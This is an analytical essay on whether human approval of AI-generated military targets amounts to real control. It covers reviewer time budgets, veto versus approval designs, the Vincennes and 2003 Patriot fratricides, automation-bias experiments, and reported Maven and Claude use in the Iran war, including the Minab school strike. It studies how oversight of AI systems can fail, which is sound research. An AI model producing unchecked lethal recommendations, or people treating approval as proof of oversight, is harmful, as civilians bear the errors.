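A bill before the US House of Representatives addresses part of the first condition. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three members introduced it in July, and it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This is sensible, because an analyst who checks a target against the same picture the software used may repeat its mistake. The bill's main requirement is looser. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and because of the "or", a distant supervisor might be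 enough.

Armies may find the fourth condition the hardest to meet, since they depend on obedience. But it applies only to the person whose approval the army presents as the human decision. A colonel who wants a launcher hit whatever the reviewer thinks can make the decision himself and sign the order. Small penalties for refusing also matter. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a 20-minute written explanation, a tired reviewer with a queue will approve doubtful cases.

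The time condition is the easiest to measure. Ten reviewers working 12 hours each have 7,200 minutes in total, so they can spend six minutes on each of 1,200 proposals. If the software doubles its output to 2,400 proposals, they have three minutes for each. Ten more reviewers would restore the six minutes, but the headquarters probably bought the software to avoid adding staff.

Reviewers are also unlikely to spend the average time on every proposal. Suppose a careful check takes 20 minutes. The reviewers might spend half a minute sorting each of the 1,200 proposals, 600 minutes in all, and then carefully check the 330 most doubtful. The other 870 get only the half minute. With 2,400 proposals, the reviewers can still check 300 carefully, but 2,100 get only half a minute. Most of the extra proposals therefore get almost no review, and if the software presents its mistakes with confidence,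 the sorting will miss them.

Dividing a period of time by the number of strikes gives the time per decision only if one person makes all the decisions one after another. An article in War on the Rocks does this with the widely cited figure of 1,000 American strikes on Iran in 24 hours and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. With ten officers working in parallel, each decision could take more than 14 minutes, and staffs may have prepared many of the targets days earlier. To judge the time condition, an outsider needs to know the number of strikes, the number of reviewers and when they did the work.

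The same article proposes a second program that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the reviewer watches. This could make six minutes of review more useful, because the reviewer could learn at once, without searching, that a launcher's last confirmed sighting is nine days old. But if both programs use the same outdated database, they will agree and both be wrong. The article also acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning can take up the time that the software saved.

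### Four hard cases

The number of options a program shows is a poor guide to whether the commander has a real alternative, as the third condition requires. A program that shows only "Strike" can meet the condition if the commander knows that jamming and rerouting are available and can ask how they scored. A list of ten entries fails it if all ten are air strikes.

The program in the strait scores rerouting, jamming and striking, but not waiting, which means keeping watch and doing nothing else. The commander can still choose to wait, but has no score to compare with the others. Suppose waiting would earn 90 if the enemy withdraws, 65 if it holds and 20 if it fires. Its expected value would be 63.5, between the strike's 67.5 and jamming's 57. Its largest regret would be 25, so it would rank first under minimax regret. The strike would also lose its lead in expected value once the chance of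 enemy fire after it passed about 25%, instead of 32%. A commander who has never seen these numbers can hardly weigh them. The staff can fix this by always scoring inaction like any other course of action.

Suppose a program identifies 100 vehicles as launchers in an hour, but ten of them are delivery trucks. The operator has time to check 60, including six of the trucks, and catches every mistake among those. If the software needs the operator's approval for each attack, aircraft attack 54 launchers and no trucks, and the 40 vehicles that nobody checked survive. If the software acts unless the operator stops it, aircraft attack 90 launchers and four trucks. The operator is equally careful in both arrangements, but in the second, aircraft attack the four trucks that the operator had no time to check.

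A veto can satisfy the conditions when the operator has time to examine every case. But if the operator does not object, the record cannot show whether they considered the target and agreed or were not paying attention. Requiring approval at least produces a record that someone acted, even if they did so carelessly.

At one headquarters, the commander tells analysts to treat the program's list of launchers as leads, find a second source for each, and drop any they doubt. At another, which uses the same program and screens, the commander expects 100 approved strikes a day and reviews the performance of analysts who refuse too many. Approvals are decisions at the first headquarters but mostly are not at the second, and an inspection of the software alone would not reveal the difference. Wood and colleagues argue that examining a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible,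 and that the context and limits of use usually matter far more.

### Air defence as the real test

Air defence crews have long worked along this line. Crews on Aegis ships can choose among several modes. In the more manual ones, someone must act before the ship fires a missile. In the most automatic, Auto-Special, the system fires at whatever matches the crew's criteria unless someone stops it. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only intervene to stop one. Its two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6.

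On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers, not the Aegis system, ordered the launch after his crew misread the radar data, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is the fullest official account and includes a review of the findings by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

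A sailor labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter after his console showed a military identification signal, which the airliner was not sending. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and the aim did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the signal may have come from another plane on the ground there. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the label. About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and the system's recorded data showed this.

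Crowe concluded that Aegis "performed as designed" and noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. But his recommendations suggest that the displays also contributed to the error. He wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending, and he wanted designers to separate crucial information from the rest, so that officers need not look back and forth between screens. Accurate data does not satisfy the information condition if it appears on the wrong screen. The Pentagon planned to change the displays and to test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and it disciplined nobody.

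Rogers had little time and bad information, but he still seems to have made a decision. He weighed the evidence he had, his crew radioed warnings, and he could have held his fire. Crowe's claim that the mistakes probably made no difference is more troubling. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the Navy had made much of the decision beforehand, when it settled that category and the rules for treating it. "Hostile until proved otherwise" works like software that acts unless someone stops it, even though people carry it out.

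Patriot crews met the opposite problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because developers had based them on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to fire. The crew had about a minute to decide. It lacked the wider radar picture because its communications equipment had not yet arrived, and its training had prepared it poorly to recognise false alarms. The crew fired, believing it was acting in self-defence.

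On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, officers who believed a ballistic missile was approaching ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, and it launched by itself.

In the Tornado case, people approved a machine's mistake that they had no means to detect, and in the F/A-18 case nobody approved anything. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator control and for changes to displays and training. More operator control would not obviously have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the crew got the altitude wrong even though the software had it right. Bainbridge (1983) identified the underlying difficulty in a paper on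 industrial control rooms, arguing that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator may be. Software takes over the routine cases and leaves people with the unusual ones, which they have had the least practice in handling.

The case for automation against incoming missiles is nevertheless strong. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying five metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half, and at 900 metres a second in about half a minute. If eight of the slower missiles arrive together and a person takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take two minutes. Nobody is aboard a missile, its speed and path distinguish it from most other things in the sky, and the whole crew may die if the ship doesn't fire. *War on the Rocks* adds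 that automated defences work only within narrow limits, against parameters a person sets in advance.

This argument depends on how reliably the software can tell missiles from aircraft, and on how many aircraft are in the area. In the 2003 invasion, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so friendly aircraft would have caused almost a third of its alarms. Over an empty sea, the same software would nearly always be right. A commander who switches to automatic mode when a raid begins, and back to approval when friendly aircraft fill the sky, can meet all four conditions for the choice of mode. But that commander is deciding about a class of targets over a period of time, not making an engagement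 decision about each one.

The argument for automating missile defense doesn't carry over to most of the software that ranks responses. The launchers on the shore of the strait have been there for days, and the commander has hours to decide. Reviewers who face 1,200 proposals in a shift are short of time because their own side's software produces proposals so quickly. Their commander can slow that software down, but can't slow an incoming missile.

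### What an approval button proves

Witnesses made related points on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing held in Washington by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said people may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. These limits are similar to the first three conditions.

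Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told the same hearing not to focus only on how autonomous a system is. The 2003 losses support him, since two Patriot batteries at different levels of automation both killed friendly airmen, and so do the two headquarters with identical software. But autonomy still matters in one respect, because it determines what happens when the human does nothing. In the example of the delivery trucks, that difference led to the loss of four trucks and their drivers. A law that ignored autonomy would therefore be as bad as one that used it as the only measure of control.

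Mysyshyn's remark raises the question of how a headquarters could demonstrate control. The refusal rate cannot show this, because a 99% approval rate might mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its proposals. A headquarters could learn more by planting false proposals among the real ones during an exercise, such as one that identifies a crane in the imagery as a launcher. If reviewers refused all 20 planted errors, the headquarters could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind. At six minutes each, the 20 false proposals would take two hours to review. The test would not measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and reviewers are probably more alert in an exercise than in the third week of a war.

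## How a recommendation changes the judgement of the person who receives it

Even a reviewer with enough information, time, alternatives and authority may judge a proposal differently because the software gave its answer first. Psychologists distinguish several such effects. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first option one sees, whoever proposed it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes and give it more weight. Algorithm aversion is distrust that leads people to reject even a program's good advice. Loss of skill takes longer, as people get worse at a task they no longer do themselves.

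Correcting officers' over-reliance on the software can make them rely on it too little. If they are told repeatedly that it makes mistakes, they may stop following its good advice as well as its bad advice.

### Following wrong advice

Suppose the program in the strait lists the launchers as targets and gives the fourth a confidence of 93%. A patrol boat captain then radios that he can see a family beside it. If an officer still approves the strike because of the 93%, that is a clear case of automation bias. The bias can also lead to inaction, as when nobody looks for a fifth launcher because it is missing from the list. A ranked list encourages both errors because it puts a precise number next to each target, looks complete and has no place for the captain's report.

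Officers may also have a selfish reason to follow the list. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by sharing responsibility with a machine. An officer whose decision turns out to be wrong can blame the list only if they followed it. Even an officer who distrusts the software could therefore approve its proposals.

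*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this subject, which used members of the public. In 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Short training courses might therefore make soldiers more prone to automation bias by moving them from the first group to the second. But the knowledge questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered them correctly, so the top group's scores mainly reflected familiarity and experience with AI.

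Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and the person could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an algorithm or a human, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. They measured the errors only in the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture.

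| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, as a share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when the algorithm was right, as a share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 45.1% | 44.4% |

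Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The third row measures this risk better than the second, which also counts rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The samples also differ in other ways, since the cadets were all volunteers from one American academy and answered three years later than the public did.

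The last row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues read it as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as averse as everyone else. But the totals roughly match the number of all easy rounds with an algorithm, which suggests that they include rounds in which the person and the algorithm already agreed. People who were already right had nothing to change after correct advice, so they should not count as having rejected it. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about half of the cadets who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one after correct advice, compared with about a fifth of the public. This rough estimate would mean that cadets made better use of good advice as well as resisting bad advice.

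In the experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases when the adviser was an algorithm and 6.1% when it was a human analyst, a difference that chance could easily explain. An officer who defers too readily to software may therefore defer too readily to human advisers as well.

### Staying close to the first plan

Anchoring affects people even when they don't trust the program. Suppose it ranks an air strike first and the staff officers think the strike is too risky. They may send fewer aircraft or attack at night, but still end up with an air strike. If the program had ranked jamming the radar first, they might have spent that time improving the jamming plan instead. The order also affects how officers compare the scores. If they start from the strike, which scores 67.5, jamming looks like a loss at 57. If they start from jamming, they might notice that the strike gains 10.5 points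 on average but scores 0 if the enemy fires. Wood and colleagues list such framing effects, in which the presentation of a choice alters the decision, among the main objections to decision-support systems.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe what looks like anchoring in a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team of officers could use Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged its use because of earlier experience, but the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made the team lose the game.

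The half hour of work on a bad plan fits anchoring, and the remark fits automation bias. To tell the two apart, organisers could give another team the same flawed plan and say that a colleague had drafted it. If that team also needed half an hour, the problem would mostly be anchoring on a first draft. This was a single game with no comparison team, so it shows only that experienced officers can make this mistake.

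In an exercise two weeks earlier, however, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. So people can move a long way from the first answer. Perhaps it is easier to reject a plan for being too aggressive than to notice that it lacks fuel or ships.

### Moore's house

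The software may also make a mistaken officer more certain. In an example credited to Andrew Moore, CENTCOM's first adviser on AI (*U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023), an analyst suspects that the enemy uses a house and asks the system for supporting evidence. The system returns thousands of items that agree, and the analyst feels sure, but all of the items may come from one source.

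A suspicion can look better supported than it is for two reasons. First, the analyst may have asked only for supporting evidence. A house that has stood in a town for years will appear in many photographs, calls and reports, and a good search engine will find those that fit the suspicion. It would probably also find thousands of items if the analyst asked for evidence that an ordinary family lived there. Second, several items may repeat one informant's report, which passed into a daily summary, then a district assessment, then a database that other analysts quoted. A language model may have paraphrased it along the way, so that the copies no longer look alike.

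Suppose that, before any report, there is a 10% chance that the launcher crews use the house. An informant says they do, and such a report is four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 31%. If the analyst sees the report in three places and treats each copy as independent, the chance appears to be 88%. With thousands of copies it would appear almost certain, though the evidence is still one informant whom nobody has checked.

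If the score rises with the number of matching items, a ranked list can hide the fact that many of them come from one source. Developers could have the program trace each item to its origin and show, for example, "3,140 items, 1 source". Tracing is hard when the origin is secret or when different agencies hold the records, but the analyst would learn more even from "origin unknown" than from a long list.

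The strategists' exercise shows a related weakness. Neither the scenario nor the students' policy proposals mentioned Taiwan, and the model never raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the inferences that unfamiliar problems require. One omission by one model from 2024 is weak evidence for such a general claim, but users should not rely on software to raise something they have left out of the question.

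### Refusing good advice

If the list ranks a plywood decoy first, officers who discover the mistake may ignore the real launchers below it. They may also reject a proposal because they cannot see the reasons for it, or because an error would kill people. The crew of the *Vincennes* is a doubtful example of such a rejection. The official investigation suggests that the crew misread the data more than it rejected a recommendation, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft the crew shot down as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

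Better evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare*, a July 2026 study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, and stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

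This is the largest of these experiments on military personnel, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers simply approve whatever a machine proposes. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the size of the gap. The comparison also shows whose advice people prefer, not whether they notice mistakes, so participants could be warier of software than of a human officer and still approve too many of its wrong targets. A commenter at Schneier on Security wondered whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching, a fair worry about any such experiment.

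In an experiment by Dobos and colleagues, labels identifying what a stranger was carrying had no detectable effect on how well people decided whether to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. The participants, 81 Australian officer cadets, played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a phone. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes.

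The 81 people judged 12 clips each, making 972 decisions, or about 324 for each kind of label if they were evenly divided. A difference of five percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. The cadets could also see the phone or the rifle for themselves. A commander who reads that a launcher is under a certain roof can usually see only what the software shows, and so has less evidence that could reveal a wrong label.

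In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The descriptions randomly varied features such as the technology's accuracy, its autonomy and the resulting casualties. The highest accuracy raised trust by 11 points compared with the lowest, but one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Full autonomy lowered trust by 9 points compared with shared control, and the largest number of civilian casualties lowered it by 31 points compared with two or fewer. International regulation raised trust by 9 points compared with none.

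These officers care about more than speed and success. But Lushenko asked for their views on an imagined technology, and they never had to accept or reject a recommendation. In the West Point experiment, people's stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. A headquarters should therefore be cautious about assuming that officers who express scepticism in a survey will check the software's proposals.

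### What happens after the hundredth proposal

Scepticism can also wear off. GZERO Media (2026) reports an account by the journalist Katrina Manson of a US Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had chosen them. This is a single case, and the targets may all have been good, but it suggests why the experiments could miss the problem. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian cadets watched about four minutes of video, so neither could show what happens to a reviewer who has seen a system be right for weeks.

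Repeated use may also weaken the skills officers need to review a recommendation. When a program drafts and ranks the responses, officers practise choosing from a list but no longer practise writing responses themselves. After a few years they may not think of a response that the program missed, and officers who join later may never have learned to. They would then find it harder to spot the software's errors, and their automation bias would get worse.

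Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, make a moral version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases, and argue that repeated deference forms a habit too. In their view, software that gives better answers can still damage a commander's judgement. They also consider it imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools.

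An army can sensibly give up a skill that a machine has made unnecessary if the machine is dependable and nobody needs the skill to supervise it. A staff that can't plan without its software will struggle if the enemy cuts its data links, and it is a poor judge of the software's plans even when the links work. Ringquist and Thompson offer an argument but no measurements, so how fast the skill fades and how much practice would preserve it remain open questions.

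### Remedies

An officer who has written down "jam the radar" before seeing the program recommend "strike" can compare the two. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about the problem before consulting the AI. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice, so there was no comparison group to show whether this helped. The War College game suggests that delay alone is not enough, since the team waited and still adopted Donovan's plan. People probably need to commit to an answer first. This takes time, and it may anchor officers on their own first idea, so they could reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

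For Moore's house, the program could show the strongest evidence against the suspicion, such as a daily school run from the front door. This is aimed at confirmation bias, but none of the experiments above tested it. The nearest evidence is the Israeli finding that more detailed information removed the gap between how people responded to software and to human officers. According to the abstract, it also made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But detail that makes people less averse to software can also make them accept a wrong target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that prompting users to verify the output works best, and that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

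*Displaying uncertainty.* The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% against 11.4%). People with some training can therefore use information about reliability, but in this case it misled them, because the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random and the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. A headquarters that displays "90%" must check that about nine in ten such proposals prove right, and check again when the enemy changes its methods, because an inaccurate figure will mislead careful users most.

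*Planting known errors.* Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation errors with a program that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a program is wrong once in 200 proposals, a reviewer who checks 20 a day sees a mistake about every ten days. One planted error a day would give that reviewer a reason to keep looking. The evidence is indirect, since a program whose accuracy varies is not the same as an accurate one with a few planted errors. Too many planted errors might teach reviewers to distrust good proposals. In a live operation, a planted target that slipped through could lead to a real strike, so it is safer to plant errors in exercises and replays of old cases. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to "break" the models in training, so that they have seen how the software fails before they depend on it.

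*Rotating unaided practice.* Staffs could plan one exercise in five without the software, or have each officer work without it for a few days a month. This should slow the loss of skill, which is why pilots practise flying by hand, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the five measures. A trial would need to follow two groups of officers for at least a year and then give both a problem with the software switched off. Unaided work will also be slower and sometimes worse, which is acceptable in an exercise but hard to justify during a battle.

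On this evidence, a headquarters that can make only one change should probably have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, on a random sample of proposals if there is no time for all. Even if this does not improve decisions, it leaves a record of how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation and whether they were right to.

### People make mistakes without software too

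Defenders of these systems can reasonably reply that an officer who uses software should be compared with one who works without it, rather than with a perfect officer. In the RAID tests, the software predicted enemy movements better than the human staff did. Tired people overlook things, fixate on a colonel's first idea and look for evidence to support it. If the software makes fewer mistakes than they do, some automation bias may be acceptable.

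An officer can make fewer errors by accepting every recommendation than by judging unaided or by reviewing each one. Suppose an unaided officer is wrong about 20 targets in 100 and a program is wrong about 5. An officer who accepts everything the program proposes has the maximum automation bias but is wrong a quarter as often as before. If the officer instead checks 100 proposals to strike and wrongly rejects 4% of the 95 good ones, that adds 3.8 errors. The officer must then catch at least 3.8 of the 5 bad proposals to match the program on its own. Many reviewers would fail to do that. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone.

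But this count treats all mistakes alike. Rejecting a good proposal lets a launcher survive, perhaps for another day, while accepting a bad one may mean a strike on a family's house. If a commander considers the second mistake ten times as bad, catching a single bad proposal in the hundred outweighs the 3.8 launchers missed. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on the relative weight of the two errors, and reporting only accuracy treats them as equally bad.

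An experiment could settle most of the factual dispute. Organisers would take past cases in which they know the truth and assign them at random to four groups: officers without the software, the software without officers, officers who see its advice before judging, and officers who judge before seeing its advice. The unaided officers would get the same cleaned data as the software. All the officers would already do this work, and the organisers would count wrong strikes and missed targets separately.

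An experiment to measure how often officers catch the software's mistakes would have to be large. Each group of officers would need to review about 90 mistakes to show with reasonable confidence whether they catch 70% of them or only 50%. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 1,800 cases per group. The organisers could shorten the experiment by adding more mistakes, but the officers would then learn to expect them and check more carefully than they would in a war. Spreading the cases over several weeks would be better, and would also show whether the officers were still checking at the end.

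## Reported use in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

No armed force has published a wartime trial of that kind. The public evidence consists of statements from officials who favour the software, accounts from unnamed insiders who are often worried about it, and leaks from unreleased government inquiries. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, warns that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the software's precise role in a particular use of force. It is easier to find out what kind of work the software did in these wars than how well it performed.

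### Maven before the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and helps staffs choose and assign targets. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that Maven had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences. Each of these commands directs US forces in a region or in a field such as cyberspace.

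The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. It compares the corps's team in 2022 with the American team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2022, American forces also had better networks, more drones and more precise weapons, which would have shrunk the team even without AI. The 2003 team was directing an invasion, while the corps was not itself at war in 2022. The comparison also does not account for mistakes, and it apparently leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the analysts elsewhere who keep its data up to date.

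Even so, the reduction in staff was probably large. If other changes had already cut the team to 200, Maven would still account for a tenfold reduction. But these numbers cover the people who process targets, and may not include the analysts who decide whether a database entry is still accurate.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials told the newspaper that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets.

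The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. People familiar with a later Pentagon review described how target lists are prepared, which includes checking that each target fits the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staffs do much of this work in minutes, when it had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

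Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name them, Arab News reports. He said humans always make the final decision, and no published account describes software launching a weapon by itself. But an approval alone does not show that anyone examined the target. Cooper did not say how long the reviewers had, what evidence they saw or how often they refused approval.

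In the first days of the war, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cooper's headquarters used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The headquarters declined to discuss particular systems. The newspaper had earlier reported that American forces used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in their January raid on Venezuela. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic replied that it could not comment on any operation and that every use must comply with its policies.

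Anthropic and the US military were in a dispute at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Euronews (2026) described the Pentagon's move away from Claude as a "challenging transition", and an expert it interviewed expected American forces to keep using Claude or another chatbot in their operations.

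This suggests that a language model had become part of routine staff work, though the reports don't link any of Claude's output to a particular strike. "Target identification" could mean that Claude proposed sites to bomb or that it summarised documents about sites analysts had already chosen.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century by child casualties. In March, Turse (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more in *Pentagon Report*. Arab News gives at least 168.

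Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, write that an initial military inquiry had found by 5 March that American forces were likely responsible for the strike. The Pentagon then began a full investigation but has not published it. Its publicly known findings come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times article appears to be Bloomberg's account. Many other outlets have since summarised that account, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

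The officials describe a series of errors that began years before the war. The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the main American targeting database listed the whole site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* adds that the school had its own website and a label on Google Maps.

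According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the entry there was not updated. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, in which the playground was visible by 2018. Either the officials' imagery was older than reported, or it was too poor for anyone to recognise a school in it.

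Before the attack, staff entered the site into Maven along with many other possible targets. Some staff expected Maven to warn them if intelligence was outdated or contradictory, but it did not. According to the Slovenian article, it is unclear why they expected this. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the administration had cut, did not review the site.

Palantir says in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This doesn't contradict the officials, who blame the staff for relying on a check that Maven did not perform. Such reliance is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that somebody has checked.

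If the officials described their findings accurately, their accounts support the claim that overreliance on AI helped the database error go uncorrected. The accounts do not show that AI chose the school. That error was there before anyone entered the site into Maven, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

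Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven. People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American planners had relied on outdated maps and databases that showed the embassy at its old address. A staff with hours instead of minutes might have trusted the same wrong entry in 2026, but somebody might also have looked at a recent image and would then have had a good chance of noticing a football pitch.

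Speed also makes rare database errors matter more. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, summarizes The Atlantic's reporting that the Pentagon claimed 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war. If one entry in 1,000 were outdated in a way that mattered, those strikes would have hit 13 wrong sites. A staff working through 50 targets a day would come across such an entry about every three weeks and would have more time to catch it.

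After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons not to attack a site. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. The check was therefore feasible, and staff had assumed something like it existed. It will help, but it will also give staff a better reason to trust the list. If it caught nine in ten of the 13 hypothetical errors, one or two would remain.

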